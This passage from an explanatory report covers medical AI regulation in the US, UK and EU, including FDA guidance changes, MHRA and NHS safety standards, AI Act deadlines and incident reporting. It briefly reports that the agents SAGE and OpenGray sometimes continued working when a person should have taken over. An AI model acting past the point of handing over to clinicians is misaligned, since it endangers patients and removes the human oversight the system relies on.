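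A 2022 law places extra duties on makers of devices that can connect to the internet. In new applications, the maker must present a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after release, show that it can supply updates, and list all the software components, including open-source ones. The FDA interprets "can connect" to include a device with a USB port, even if nobody intends to put it online. So a maker can't avoid these duties just by telling hospitals to keep its planning software offline.

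### The dispute over the FDA's change

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the January guidance would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The 2022 version had many critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee. They argued that the FDA had added conditions that weren't in the law and held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The rule against single recommendations was awkward for cancer care, because sometimes only one drug is sensible and a longer list would just add worse options.

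But the FDA made the change without asking for public comment, and Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules, wonder whether it put innovation ahead of patient safety. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) notes that the next day the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, argue that independent research now has to do some of the work that FDA review would have done. They are researchers at the University of Maryland and see two main gaps:

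- **Agents.** With ordinary decision support, a person checks each answer. An agent works alone and calls a doctor when it thinks a case is difficult, but AI is much worse at recognising its limits than at passing medical exams. Companies have little reason to make it more cautious if no regulator demands it.
- **Handovers.** When an AI passes a case to a doctor, too little detail may hide a problem and too much may bury it. Nobody knows which format works best, and being able to trace the AI's reasoning doesn't solve this.

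The research would need data that the companies hold and don't have to share.

SAGE and OpenGray's full agent both sometimes carried on when a person should have taken over, which supports the first concern. Both would still be devices, so the January change doesn't affect them directly. The change matters more for drug advisers, because hospitals may now have to test these themselves. A large cancer centre can do that, but a small clinic probably can't.

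The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Cooley calls this concern controversial, partly because the FDA's guidance cites only one article from 2004. The FDA's case is stronger than its guidance suggests, because much better evidence now exists, such as the mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

### The rules in the United Kingdom

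Britain regulates medical AI under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002. A radiotherapy planner clearly counts as a device, and because it influences a machine that emits dangerous radiation, an independent approved body has to assess it. Whether a chatbot counts depends on its intended purpose, and a disclaimer isn't enough to decide that. Participants in the MHRA's workshops gave weight to disclaimers in the abstract, but they judged concrete products mainly by what the products did. TORTUS, a tool meant only to write notes, produced possible out-of-scope content in about 39% of real notes without active safeguards and 20% with them.

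The third phase of the MHRA's Airlock opened on 6 October 2026 and focuses on monitoring products after release. None of the 11 products in the first two phases planned radiotherapy. The closest was OncoFlow, which matches breast cancer patients to treatment guidelines for tumour boards. The Airlock's reports, including those from July 2026, are not formal guidance, so a hospital can use their methods but can't cite them as proof of compliance.

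In May 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations that would let manufacturers make pre-approved software changes without full recertification. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* explains that an approved body would first have to accept the plan for these changes. Devices in the lowest-risk class, which includes TORTUS, couldn't use this route. Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform* says the draft also contains explicit cybersecurity duties.

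A separate commission that the MHRA set up published its advice in September. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it wants new AI models to start with a restricted licence, like a learner driver, and gain wider use under supervision. It also recommends continuous monitoring and stronger powers for the regulator. The government published these proposals without yet accepting them and promised to respond later. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents to the commission's call for evidence thought the current rules insufficient, though dissatisfied people are more likely to answer such calls.

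In England, the NHS has its own clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the software. Both require a hazard log, a safety case, and a clinical safety officer who is a registered health professional. They apply to health IT systems whether or not these are medical devices, so an NHS hospital that builds a general chatbot into its cancer clinic's software needs a safety case even if the MHRA has no role. The hospital's safety case also has to cover local matters that the maker can't know, such as who reviews plans when the usual physicist is away.

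### The rules in the European Union

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts software that controls or directly influences a radiation treatment machine in class IIb, its second-highest risk class. An independent body must therefore assess a radiotherapy planner. Most software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher. A hospital may build a device for its own patients under lighter rules, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets their needs.

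The AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. These duties include risk management, data quality, records, human oversight and security. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses.

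A planner already on the market by August 2028 comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This transition makes sense for stable products, but a maker might delay a useful improvement to avoid these duties. The AI Act does allow for changes that the maker planned and assessed from the start.

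The overlap between the two laws may shrink. The July regulation lets the European Commission limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would go further and make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

Under the AI Act, a general chatbot isn't high-risk just because someone asks it about cancer. Its maker has other duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. But a hospital that turns the chatbot into a treatment adviser may take on a maker's legal duties, because it has given the system a new purpose.

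| | Radiotherapy planner | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A device that needs FDA review | Usually not a device, unless its maker intends it for medical use and no exemption applies |
| United Kingdom | A device that needs independent assessment, plus the NHS standards in England | Depends on its intended purpose, but the NHS standards can apply even if it isn't a device |
| European Union | A class IIb device, with AI Act duties from August 2028 | General AI Act duties, but a medical purpose can make it a high-risk device |

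### What incident reports show

Nobody knows how often medical AI harms patients. American device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals have narrower reporting duties. In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for judging their safety. It was built for equipment that visibly breaks, whereas an AI that gives slightly worse advice to one group of patients may never cause an event that anyone recognises. These duties don't apply to software that isn't legally a device, so the January change may also reduce what the FDA learns about drug advisers.

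Britain tightened its rules in June 2025. Freshfields' *UK medical devices regulation* lists mandatory monitoring plans, shorter deadlines for reporting incidents and a duty to analyse trends. But the MHRA's pilot report found that users and manufacturers underuse the reporting systems, including the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff can report problems. It also found that people often notice over-reliance on AI only after harm has occurred, if at all.

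Active monitoring can find such problems earlier. In the same pilot, a monitoring tool called FAMOS tracked AI use at two hospital sites, where researchers reviewed 180 reports. The monitoring revealed a pattern of over-reliance on AI at one site. The causes included tiredness, time pressure and inexperience. Incident reports would not have shown this pattern, because nothing had visibly gone wrong.

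The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals set up AI governance, monitor quality, assess risk and bias, train staff, and share reports of AI safety events confidentially, but accreditation doesn't depend on following it. Confidential sharing helps hospitals learn from each other, but the public can't see which products cause problems. Britain's commission wants people to be able to look up incidents for each AI device.

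To improve reporting, incident forms should record whether an AI was involved, which version was running, which sources it used and what the reviewer saw. Otherwise, if the oncologist signs the throat patient's false 77 Gy prescription and someone discovers it later, the report may contain only "wrong dose prescribed", and nobody will connect it with the same error at another hospital. Hospitals would also need to record how many patients the AI had helped plan treatment for, since ten incidents in 500 plans would be alarming and ten in 500,000 might not be.
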